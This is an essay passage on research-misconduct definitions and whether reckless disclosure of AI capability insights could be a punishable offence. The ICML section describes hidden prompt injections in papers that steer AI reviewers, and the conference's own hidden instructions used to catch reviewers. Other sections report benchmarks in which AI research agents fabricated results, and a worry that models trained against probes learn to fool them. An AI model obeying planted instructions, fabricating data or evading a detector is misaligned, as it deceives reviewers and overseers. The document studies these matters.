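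A published policy doesn't prove that staff feel safe using it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a post quoted by Willison, described an OpenAI exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later said it was removing some of this language and had created a hotline for concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The 2026 letter still described colleagues as afraid to speak.

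### The exemption that a misconduct rule would need

A misconduct rule that doesn't exempt whistleblowing could weaken the protection whistleblowers have now. SB 53 restrains employers, and a conference or professional society is not the whistleblower's employer. A company that couldn't lawfully dismiss someone for contacting the attorney general might instead accuse them of reckless disclosure.

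The exemption should therefore be broader than SB 53. A workable version could have five parts:

- **Confidential reports:** a researcher may give a regulator, a lawyer or the company's board any technical detail needed to check the danger.
- **People covered:** contractors, outside evaluators and former staff have the same protection as employees.
- **Honest mistakes:** reasonable belief in a danger is enough, even if the danger turns out not to exist or would harm fewer than 50 people.
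- **Public warnings:** a researcher may tell the public what the danger is while leaving out the working method.
- **Burden of proof:** the accuser has to show that the exemption does not apply.

The exemption would cover telling a regulator about a danger, but not publishing the method behind it. For example, the evaluator who found the hacking code could send it to the attorney general, who needs it to test her claim, and could announce that the company's safety test is wrong. Posting the code would not be exempt, because it would give hackers the capability she was warning about.

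A company can, however, dismiss a warning that arrives without evidence. In their "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, current and former AI company staff addressed this problem by asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that nobody should release more than necessary. A misconduct rule could likewise require people to try other channels before going public. If a regulator ignored the evaluator, she could publish her test results and let a trusted outside expert confirm them, still without releasing the code.

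Describing the danger sometimes reveals part of the method. For example, anyone who warns that a company's new design makes its model harder to monitor also tells competitors that the design may be worth trying. An exemption should still cover that warning, because regulators can't investigate a danger that nobody is allowed to mention, and competitors would still have to do most of the development themselves.

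## What happened when misconduct definitions were widened

Governments, funders and universities have widened their definitions of research misconduct several times since the 1980s. Supporters hoped to catch wrongs that fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (FFP) miss, while opponents feared that officials would use vague wording against original work. In the United States, neither outcome seems to have been common. In Denmark, a broad definition led to a finding against a well-known author, but a government ministry later overturned it.

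### The open-ended clause in the United States

Until the 1980s, American scientists mostly policed themselves. An employer might punish someone who invented results, but the law generally did not. The National Academies trace the change to a series of well-publicised fabrication and plagiarism cases. In 1981 Representative Albert Gore chaired hearings on fraud in biomedical research, and Congress came to see faking results in publicly funded studies as cheating taxpayers. A 1985 law required institutions that applied for Public Health Service money to set up a process to review reports of "scientific fraud".

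The definitions that followed went well beyond fraud. The Public Health Service's included an open-ended clause covering "other practices that seriously deviate from those that are commonly accepted", and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had a similar clause. NSF also made it misconduct to retaliate against someone who had reported suspected misconduct, unless that person had acted in bad faith.

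The most famous disputes of the period had little to do with the new wording. Thereza Imanishi-Kari, a pathologist at Tufts University, faced allegations of fabricating and falsifying immunology data, and Robert Gallo and Mikulas Popovic of the National Institutes of Health faced allegations of falsification. After long and bitter proceedings, the final decision-makers found none of the three guilty of misconduct. The allegations concerned offences that everyone accepted as misconduct, so even a narrow definition can leave researchers under suspicion for years.

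### Sexual offences on research trips

The clause became controversial because of one case. In November 1989, NSF's Office of Inspector General (OIG) received allegations against a researcher who took students on research trips abroad. According to the OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*, investigators conducted extensive interviews, collected affidavits and concluded that he had been involved in 16 incidents of sexual wrongdoing with female students. The incidents took place at the research site, on the way there, and in his home, car and office. The OIG thought many could be classed as sexual assaults.

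To call the incidents research misconduct, the inspector general's office had to connect them to research. It argued that they were an integral part of how the man performed as a researcher and mentor, and that they therefore seriously deviated from accepted research practices and met NSF's definition. It recommended debarment, a ban on receiving federal funds.

The argument is weak where it treats mentoring as part of research. If everything a supervisor does to a student counts as research, the clause covers bullying, theft and assault as well as bad science, which is why Schachman thought the case belonged to the university and the police. But the inspector general was trying to stop a man from taking more students abroad at public expense, and officials in 1989 may not have had a better way to do it.

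Harassment by researchers now has its own rules in at least some places. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes a researcher who harassed a graduate student on their team in Antarctica. NSF banned the researcher from US Antarctic facilities for three years for violating its Polar Code of Conduct. A closing memo by NSF OIG (2025), apparently about the same case, adds that NSF thought it more likely than not that the harassment had happened, and that the Justice Department declined to prosecute. NSF used the same standard of proof as in a research misconduct case but did not have to classify harassment as research misconduct. The sanction was also narrower than a ban on all federal funding.

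A conduct code worked here because NSF controls who may use the stations. An AI safety organisation could apply a similar code to people who use its offices, grants or computing clusters, but it has no such control over an independent researcher who posts her own training technique.

### The Ryan Commission's alternative

In 1995 a commission that Congress had set up tried to replace the whole approach. People usually call it the Ryan Commission, after its chairman, the Harvard professor Kenneth Ryan. It's the same body that described FFP as neither narrow nor precise. Its members began with a principle, that scientists should be truthful and fair, and then gave three examples of misconduct:

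- **Misappropriation:** intentionally or recklessly plagiarising, or using information from a manuscript or grant application in breach of a reviewer's duty of confidentiality.
- **Interference:** the offence of sabotage already described.
- **Misrepresentation:** stating a significant falsehood, or leaving out a fact so that the whole becomes one, "with intent to deceive, or in reckless disregard for the truth".

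The commission included interference because witnesses had told it about researchers who sabotaged colleagues' experiments or took vital data. It thought vandalism laws often couldn't deal with such cases, whereas Schachman had assumed two years earlier that they could.

The evaluator who hides a company's payment might have been guilty of misrepresentation. If he had called his test "independent", leaving out the payment would have made an otherwise accurate report misleading. If he had said nothing about independence, a panel would have had to decide whether readers would assume that nobody had paid him. The researcher who posts the training trick would not have been guilty of misconduct, since everything she wrote was true and her own work.

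The commission also proposed a separate kind of "professional misconduct", which included repeatedly breaking research regulations after receiving notice. This addresses the complaint that people don't know what a rule forbids, because the accused has already been warned. It would do less to prevent harm from publishing capability insights, because a single post can do all the harm before anyone issues a warning.

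Scientists disagreed about the Research Integrity Commission's report. Goodman's *Scientists Are Split Over Findings Of Research Integrity Commission* quotes Richard Horton, the editor of the *Lancet*, who called it "a superb piece of analysis". Ralph Bradshaw, the president of a federation of American biology societies, called it "an attack on American science". The leaders of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, also opposed the report's definition of misconduct.

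According to the National Academies, one of the critics' two main objections was that a principle followed by examples was "vague and open-ended". They had a point, because the commission had written that misconduct was "not limited to" its examples. It had defined interference carefully but also allowed for offences it hadn't defined at all. A field that wants credit for precise categories would have to make its list of offences exhaustive.

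The other objection was that a rule against leaving out facts might turn a missing citation into misconduct. This seems overstated, because an accuser would have had to show that the omission created a significant falsehood and that the author meant to deceive or didn't care about the truth. Very few missing citations would meet that test. But precise wording doesn't necessarily persuade people who distrust the officials applying it. The government later adopted many of the commission's other recommendations but abandoned its definition.

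### The common definition and the verdict on the clause

The Office of Science and Technology Policy published a draft of the common federal policy in October 1999, received 237 sets of comments within two months, and issued the final version in December 2000. The final version defined misconduct as only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. NSF had defended the open-ended clause for years, but it now uses the same three offences, according to a December 2024 letter from its Office of Inspector General.

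In 2017, the National Academies thought both sides of the argument over the clause had exaggerated. After the research-trip case, the clause stayed in force for years, and no other use of it seems to have been controversial. The Academies also found no evidence that it had discouraged innovative research, so they saw reason to doubt some of the arguments against it. But they thought it was unclear whether anyone had particularly missed the clause since 2000. They still saw a danger that one controversial or badly handled case could cause turmoil and make the investigating body lose credibility.

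Nobody seems to have compared what scientists attempted before and after the clause, so the finding about innovation doesn't rule out self-censorship. One reason few people missed the clause may be that many universities put it in their own policies.

### What universities added

The survey behind the National Academies' count of broad university definitions examined the policies of 183 US research institutions (the Academies give the number as 189). It found that 59% went beyond the federal standard. These were the most common additions:

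| Addition to FFP | Share of the 183 institutions |
|---|---|
| Other serious deviations | 45.4% |
| Serious breaches of research rules | 23.0% |
| Misusing confidential material | 15.8% |
| Wrongdoing connected with a misconduct case, such as a cover-up | 14.8% |
| Authorship abuses apart from plagiarism | 14.2% |
| Further kinds of deceptive data handling | 13.1% |
| Stealing or wrongly taking property | 10.4% |

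About three quarters of the institutions with a broader definition (45.4 ÷ 59) included the clause that the federal government had dropped. Most of the broader definitions dated from 2001 or later, after the government dropped it. Universities may have wanted to fill the gap, or many may only have been rewriting their policies because the federal rules had changed. Institutions with the least research funding were more likely to have a broader definition than better-funded ones.

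Private funders can do the same. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity, adopted a policy in 2007 that covers fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and other serious deviations, "such as the abuse or mistreatment of human or animal research subjects".

The survey shows that broad definitions are common, which is some evidence that they are workable, but it doesn't show that they are fair or useful. Universities don't report findings on these extra offences to federal agencies, and the agencies don't review them, so there are no national figures on how many people universities have punished under the clause, or for what.

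The additions also address problems already familiar to universities. Misuse of confidential information might cover a researcher who leaks a colleague's training method, but not one who posts her own. Fewer than a tenth of the institutions had added hiding a financial interest, perhaps because universities usually have separate rules on conflicts of interest.

### Denmark and Bjørn Lomborg

The Danish Medical Research Council set up a committee on scientific dishonesty in 1992, and by 1998 Denmark had committees for every branch of science. Their definition covered acts or omissions that produced a "falsification or distortion of the scientific message", as well as gross misrepresentation of a person's part in the work. It listed nine specific offences, including fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and "consciously distorted reproduction of others' results".

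In 2003 the committees considered complaints about Bjørn Lomborg's *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which argues against the view that the world's environmental problems are getting worse, and found that he had committed scientific dishonesty. The Danish Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation overturned the controversial finding. According to the National Academies, the ministry thought that the committees had too little evidence and argument, and that their definition of dishonesty was too broad.

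Several years later Denmark adopted a narrower definition. The 2014 text listed falsification, fabrication, plagiarism and "other serious violations of good scientific practice", committed intentionally or through gross negligence. This was still fairly broad, since the phrase "other serious violations" is close to the American clause and gross negligence is easier to prove than recklessness. The new definition dropped the idea of distorting a message, which requires a panel to decide what a fair summary of the evidence would have looked like.

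The Lomborg case matters more for AI safety than the American ones. Lomborg had taken a side in a public argument about how much danger the world was in, and his accusers thought he had misused evidence to make the danger look smaller. A panel hearing a case of reckless disclosure would also have to take a view on a public argument about danger, and it would have less evidence. The Danish committees could compare Lomborg's book with the studies it cited, whereas the harm from publishing a training trick lies mostly in the future.

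One mishandled case is little evidence of how often such cases would occur, but even one could damage a new misconduct body. With a small staff and no statutory powers, the body would depend on its reputation, and if its first finding were against a prominent critic of AI safety, half the field might stop cooperating with it.

### The British list

A survey that the Academies cite found that 22 of the 40 countries that do the most research and development had a national misconduct policy. All 22 policies covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (FFP), and many covered more. Britain's research funders have adopted a much broader definition than FFP and have not abandoned it.

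The 2013 list by Research Councils UK had entries for misrepresentation and for breach of duty of care. Misrepresentation covered failing to declare interests, suppressing relevant findings and claiming false qualifications. Breach of duty of care, "whether deliberately, recklessly or by gross negligence", included putting people involved in the research, or their reputations, in danger without their consent and proper safeguards. Researchers also had to take reasonable care that participants knew who was sponsoring the work.

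The *Policy on the Governance of Good Research Practice* (2025) from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, has replaced that list. The policy was first approved in January 2022 and last updated on 1 April 2026. It uses the definition of misconduct in *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity* (2025), an agreement among British research bodies that binds all funders who sign it. UK CORI's *Concordat to Support Research Integrity relaunch* (2025) gave organisations until April 2026 to comply.

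The current text keeps both older ideas. Misrepresentation of interests now means failing to declare "competing interests of researchers or funders of a study". The definition of breach of duty of care is shorter and applies to "humans involved in research". It no longer includes the duty to tell participants about sponsors, although researchers must still obtain informed consent. Unlike the 2013 list, the Concordat also treats it as misconduct to inappropriately silence people with legal tools, such as nondisclosure agreements, when handling an allegation.

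A British university with UKRI funding could therefore use the existing wording to investigate the evaluator who hid a company's payment. It would find it much harder to act against the researcher with the training trick. The people she puts at risk aren't involved in her research, so under the text she owes them no duty of care.

However, the Concordat counts failure to meet "legal, ethical and professional obligations" as misconduct, and introduces its list of such failures with "for example". Most of the examples concern participants, animals, personal data or peer review, but one is about protecting the environment, which is a duty to outsiders. If AI safety researchers agreed on a protocol for releasing dangerous results, and British universities accepted it as a professional obligation, ignoring it might become punishable as misconduct without any change to the national definition,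 even if the protocol itself set no penalties.

The broad definition is less clear. The Concordat defines misconduct generally as "behaviours and deliberate actions" that fall short of principles such as honesty, rigour, and care and respect. It distinguishes questionable practices from "intentional" misconduct, but several of its examples of misconduct require only recklessness or gross negligence. It also acknowledges that it may be hard to tell questionable practices from misconduct without an investigation. Schachman would have said that researchers should be able to tell the difference before they act.

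British employers must publish a yearly table of the number and types of misconduct allegations they receive and investigations they carry out. Someone who collected those tables could learn how often people are accused of hiding interests or breaching a duty of care, and how often those accusations lead to an investigation. That would be better evidence about the effects of broad definitions than anything available from the United States.

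### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Machine learning conferences have recently been quick to create their own misconduct categories. Some authors had begun putting instructions in their papers, hidden from human readers, that told AI models to write a favourable review. In July 2025 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* calling this "scientific misconduct". ICML's reviewers weren't supposed to use AI to write reviews at all, but the organisers said this didn't excuse the hidden instructions. They compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one.

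The organisers had learnt of the practice only after choosing which papers to accept. They found a handful of accepted papers with such instructions but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and rejection seemed too severe for people who had probably booked their travel. Instead, they reported the authors to ICML's board and oversight committee.

*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes another author, whose paper a major conference rejected for "scientific misconduct" because it contained a hidden prompt. The conference's policies didn't explicitly forbid hidden prompts, and the author hadn't realised that using one was a problem. Schachman warned about this situation, but the example isn't very sympathetic, because most researchers could guess that secretly instructing a reviewer is wrong.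 NSF's inspector general similarly argued that scientists know the customs of their profession.

For 2026, ICML's organisers wrote the offence into *Peer-review Ethics*, which forbids any attempt at "prompt injection", meaning text inserted to manipulate an AI model. ICML can reject every paper the author has submitted, even if some co-authors did not know about the injection. It also collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give the list to other conferences and journals that ask for it. Being listed is close to a misconduct finding that follows a person from job to job, but ICML does not have to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness, as federal rules require.

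ICML then used hidden instructions itself, to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies reviewers worked under. One banned AI models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any AI model to include both in its review. A person then checked every match.

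ICML's organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They rejected 497 papers because the author responsible for reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken the rule. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and said they weren't judging anyone's intentions. They expected to miss many offenders, since anyone who knew about the detection method could get around it.

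Reactions to enforcement on this scale were mixed. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). When the NeurIPS conference copied the method, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that it treated reviewers as suspects. He had found one of the organisers' hidden prompts in a paper, assumed that the paper's authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have corrected the same mistake.

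These rules show that a field can add an offence within a year when the act cheats the process everyone depends on and leaves evidence in a file. Neither condition holds for reckless disclosure. The organisers took almost the opposite approach to harmful research. Under ICML's research ethics guidelines, authors should discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but needn't comprehensively cover the risks of "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". A cheaper way to train any large model would be a general-purpose method.

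### Invented citations as fabrication

It's also possible to cover new behaviour without adding a category, by reading an old one more broadly. AI models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. Most people have treated these as sloppy scholarship, and so did Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, until they changed their minds. They now argue that such a citation can be fabrication under the US federal definition if three things are true:

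1. A researcher used an AI tool that produced a nonexistent citation.
2. The citation serves as data, because it directly supports the findings.
3. The researcher didn't check the tool's output, and so showed indifference to a known risk of fabrication.

The second condition matters most. A fake reference in an introduction is embarrassing but isn't data, whereas in a review of a drug's side effects, the cited papers are the evidence. If the review reports that five of 100 papers mention a certain reaction, and none of the five exists, the author has reported results that nobody observed. Resnik and Hosseini support this reading with a US government definition of data as recorded facts that researchers need to validate findings. They also quote a similar European definition, which fits less well because it excludes scientific publications.

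They reject the objection that this stretches the rule beyond what its drafters had in mind, arguing that it applies an existing rationale to new technology. They also say universities would not be overwhelmed with cases, because most invented citations don't serve as data and nobody is proposing to audit the old literature.

The argument that an invented citation counts as fabrication is persuasive for the narrow class of papers it covers. It also has an advantage over a new category, since universities already have the procedures and authority to handle fabrication. But it depends on the invented citation putting something false into the research record. Someone might try a similar argument about a hidden sponsor, perhaps by claiming that readers need to know who paid for a result in order to validate it. "Fabrication" cannot be read broadly enough to cover a training trick that works,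 because reporting the trick puts nothing false into the record.

### Misconduct lists for AI research agents

AI systems now carry out research themselves, and their testers have needed lists of what counts as cheating. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) lists 11 categories, drawn from social media, research papers, peer reviews and developers' discussions. They include peeking at test data, choosing flattering metrics, inventing steps in a procedure and fabricating results when data are missing. All 11 concern the truth or reliability of the research rather than harm to outsiders.

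The researchers then gave seven AI models 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with no data in it. The correct response was to say so and stop. They reported problems in 34.2% of 231 runs, but human annotators found explicit misconduct in only 36 runs, or 15.6%. In the other runs counted as problems, the work was poor or incomplete but was not misconduct by the test's own definition. For example, a model might make up data and admit it. Including these runs more than doubled the reported rate, a small example of how a broad label can make readers think worse of the accused than the evidence warrants.

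*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contains the only list here with an entry resembling reckless disclosure. The team asked 47 researchers in AI, physics and medicine what violations they had observed, and turned the answers into 18 types of misconduct in three families: bias, deception and "forbidden research". The last covers potentially dangerous or unethical work, including unauthorised data use and "dual-use blindness".

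Each of the 18 types appears in a pair of tasks, one with an improper request and one in which a detail, such as an ethics board's approval, makes the request legitimate. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, had to label each request as one of the 18 types or as legitimate. They chose correctly in 71.9% of the improper cases but only 41.6% of the legitimate ones. They often took a suspicious-looking feature, such as excluded data, as proof of wrongdoing even when the researcher had documented a good reason for it. The list of labels may have encouraged this, since only one of the 19 options was for legitimate work. A misconduct panel wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake, but a long list of offences gives it more chances to.

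The inclusion of dual-use blindness suggests that at least some working researchers regard ignoring harmful uses as a violation. It's thin evidence for a shared norm, since the survey was small and a category in a test for AI models doesn't bind any human. The name also describes a different fault from the one AI safety researchers worry about most. Blindness means failing to notice a danger, which would be negligence under the Model Penal Code, while the researcher who posts the training trick has noticed the danger and posts it anyway.

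## Whether reckless disclosure can be defined and proved

A rule against reckless disclosure would need a definition that an investigator could apply. The definition below is only an illustration and combines parts of trade secret law, Conjecture's policy and the Model Penal Code.

### A sample offence

A researcher commits reckless disclosure if all six of these things are true:

1. They shared a capability insight, meaning one that would directly and substantially help others build more capable AI.
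2. The insight was not already public in a form that developers could readily use.
3. They shared it outside the group agreed for the project or, if there was no such group, with anyone who had not promised to keep it confidential.
4. They knew of a substantial risk that sharing it would contribute to serious harm, and the expected benefits did not justify that risk.
5. No competent reviewer from outside the project had cleared it.
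6. They were not trying to warn anyone of a danger, or they disclosed much more than the warning needed.

The word "directly" matters because almost any safety result helps developers a little. A safer product sells better, and sales pay for larger models.

The words "readily use" matter because researchers propose many ideas that nobody takes up. An obscure paper may have little effect until a well-known scientist explains it in a conference keynote or someone releases working code. If "public" meant only that the idea had appeared somewhere, a defence lawyer could win most cases by searching for an earlier source. But under the looser "readily use" wording, a researcher could be guilty of repeating something that anyone could have read.

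The fourth element adapts the federal definition of "recklessly" to a risk of harm. It also requires the risk to be unjustified, as the Model Penal Code does. Without that requirement, a researcher who published a very useful safety technique knowing it carried some risk would be guilty. "Serious harm" would need a threshold. California's figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident is precise, but an accuser could hardly ever trace such an incident to one training method.

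A researcher could avoid any charge by having a result cleared before disclosing it, perhaps by a committee like the one Navaie proposes for withholding results. The sixth element is a shortened version of the whistleblower exemption.

### Three invented cases

Suppose the researcher with the cheaper way to train large models tests it on three sizes of model and finds that it halves the cost each time. She writes to a friend that careless developers will gain most from it and that people could die as a result. Two colleagues ask her to show it to an outside reviewer, but she refuses and posts the method and code that evening. This is a clear breach if the panel agrees that cheaper training can lead to serious harm. Her message shows what she believed, but few researchers would put such a belief in writing.

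In the second case, a doctoral student studies why small models memorise their training data. He finds a way to discard most of the data without making the models worse, and publishes it after his supervisor agrees that it won't work on large models. A year later, a company uses it to cut the cost of training its biggest model by a third. The student has helped others build more capable AI, and nobody outside the project cleared the paper. But he didn't know of the risk, so he was mistaken or at worst negligent, and is not guilty of reckless disclosure.

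The researcher's case is harder to judge if a stranger had emailed him the day before, warning that the method would scale, and he had read the email and disagreed. If any warning makes a risk "known", even an uninformed person could make a researcher liable for it, but if warnings never count, researchers who dismiss them are less likely to be found reckless than those who take them seriously. A panel could ask whether he had reasons at the time for rejecting the warning, and whether anything he wrote then shows them.

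In the third case, a safety team at a nonprofit finds a way to train chatbots to admit when they don't know something. The team expects users to trust the chatbots more and companies to earn more, and it knows that some of the money will pay for bigger models. It publishes anyway, because it thinks AI that misleads people is more dangerous than a slightly richer AI industry.

| Element | Training trick | Student's method | Honest chatbots |
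|---|---|---|---|
| Capability insight | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Disputed |
| Not public in usable form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared outside the agreed group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known and unjustified risk | Yes | No | Known, perhaps justified |
| No outside clearance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No warning purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Breach | No breach | Depends on the panel |

Two reasonable panels could reach opposite verdicts on the nonprofit's team. One that took "directly" strictly would clear the team, because its method doesn't make any model cheaper to train. Another that regarded honesty as a skill would call the method a capability insight and then weigh its benefits against its risks.

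### Whether others would soon have found it

The people who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were in much the same position as the nonprofit's team. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers had to build and study basic alignment methods before they could make progress on harder ones. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up AI.

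In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which developers had used since 2020, and ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, made it easy to try, and released it when the public didn't realise how good language models had become. He thought training the model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

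The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept that. But in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. The critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

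So two well-informed people roughly agreed about the money, but their estimates of the time still differed by a factor of four to eight. A misconduct panel would also have to decide how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF (the critic estimated half or more) and how much sooner RLHF arrived because of the person accused.

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. The critic said that an RLHF team at another organisation, with no close connection to Christiano, would be better evidence. A panel could look for the same kind of evidence, but to provide it, rival companies would have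 to reveal unpublished work.

The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as new evidence. Sydney behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the method probably mattered more than Christiano had thought. But the claim that Microsoft had done so was an outsider's guess, and a professional body couldn't make Microsoft confirm it.

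The defence that others would soon have found an insight also has a weakness. A researcher who says that a rival would have published her trick within a month is admitting that little would have been lost if she had waited a month. Christiano found a similar argument the most compelling one against his own work on RLHF. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well until models had grown larger than GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

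A rule based on what the researcher had reason to believe when she published could avoid some of this. If she knew that two other groups were close to the same result, she had less reason to expect harm, whether or not they would have succeeded. What she had reason to believe is easier to establish than what would have happened if she had not published.

### Interpretability and the different kinds of harm

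Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, now raises similar questions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of 80 papers from three companies, noted that such work can sometimes make AI both safer and more capable. The company Goodfire has since made that combination part of its plan. Its *Intentional Design* (February 2026) described using an understanding of what a model is learning to guide the model's training. The first example was a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

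The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview from March 2026, explains the method. Goodfire trains a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise hallucinations. It uses the probe to steer the model as it runs and to reward the model during further training. Goodfire's example is much like the invented method for honest chatbots and could help companies sell better products. The example doesn't show how much, if at all, interpretability has sped up AI.

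In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 forum discussion, critics of Goodfire worry that training a model against a detector eventually makes the detector unreliable, because the model may learn to fool it. Another participant thought that connecting interpretability tools to rewards could be very helpful in some kinds of AI, and compared this to how compassion might work in the human brain. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire agreed in the interview that their techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, but argued that AI was advancing so fast that researchers should explore every possible path.

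*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, also warns of deliberate misuse. It still opposes halting alignment research, arguing that badly aligned models already do harm and would do more if they acted with less supervision.

The sample offence would not cover any of these concerns unless the work also counted as a capability insight. A drafter could add spoiling safety tools and deliberate misuse as separate grounds, but the rule would then cover a large part of alignment research, and researchers would struggle to tell which papers needed clearance.

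*Safetywashing* (2024) suggests a way to make the line between safety and capability less a matter of opinion. It describes decisions about which areas count as safety-relevant as "often sociological rather than scientific", and asks creators of safety tests to report how closely scores track general capability. If more capable models nearly always score higher, improving the score may just mean building a more capable model. This comparison could help a panel reject a false claim that a paper was about safety. It wouldn't show the effects of publishing a particular method, which could improve safety in its own right and still make training cheaper.

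### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Biologists have more experience judging dangerous papers before publication. In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had each found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

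The board wanted the public to learn that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but it feared someone could use the details to make the virus. In December it recommended publishing the papers without those details. The advice was not binding, but according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed with it, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

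In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and clarified their results. They then revised both manuscripts, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* confirms that the papers came out in *Nature* and *Science* that May and June.

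The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was a mistake, because by March the board had clearer manuscripts, new unpublished evidence about the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. The split over Fouchier's paper is more worrying for anyone designing a misconduct panel, because all 18 voting members had the same text. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term.

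They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought the findings could help health officials monitor the virus, while the minority thought that concentrating on these mutations might distract officials from more important natural ones. If there was a right answer about what the paper enabled, at least a third of the specialists on the board got it wrong. One hard case is weak evidence of how often experts err. But if Fouchier had published without asking anyone, it would have been hard to convict him of ignoring a risk that two thirds of such a board thought acceptable.

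The board's test allowed restricting publication only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk to the public, or if the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. A training method would rarely meet the first condition, because any harm would come later, from a system that developers built with it. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone might say the second condition is easily met, but many AI researchers would disagree.

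### The current rules for dangerous biology

By contrast, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment. The policy covers an experiment if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes, and could also have significant negative consequences for society.

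An independent review body must advise before the government funds research that only has the potential to produce such an outcome. Research has that potential if relevant experts would generally expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, so one that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The individual scientist's beliefs are irrelevant.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and other penalties may apply under existing law. If a project unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, its leader must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise such research can bring the same penalties as failing to report it, so the government can punish a scientist who never noticed the danger. This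 is stricter than a recklessness standard, but the government is setting conditions on its own funding and doesn't have to find anyone guilty of research misconduct.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness agency, states that the policy is not intended to stop researchers from publishing. Journals may choose to review risky manuscripts more strictly. But a scientist whose project needs outside review must agree to a plan that can include limits on sharing information, and could lose funding for ignoring it. The offence would then be breaking an agreed plan, which is much easier to prove than recklessness.

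The policy lists seven outcomes, but biologists still find it unclear. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected to the breadth of the categories and warned that shutting down the research they cover would make it harder to respond to infectious diseases. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

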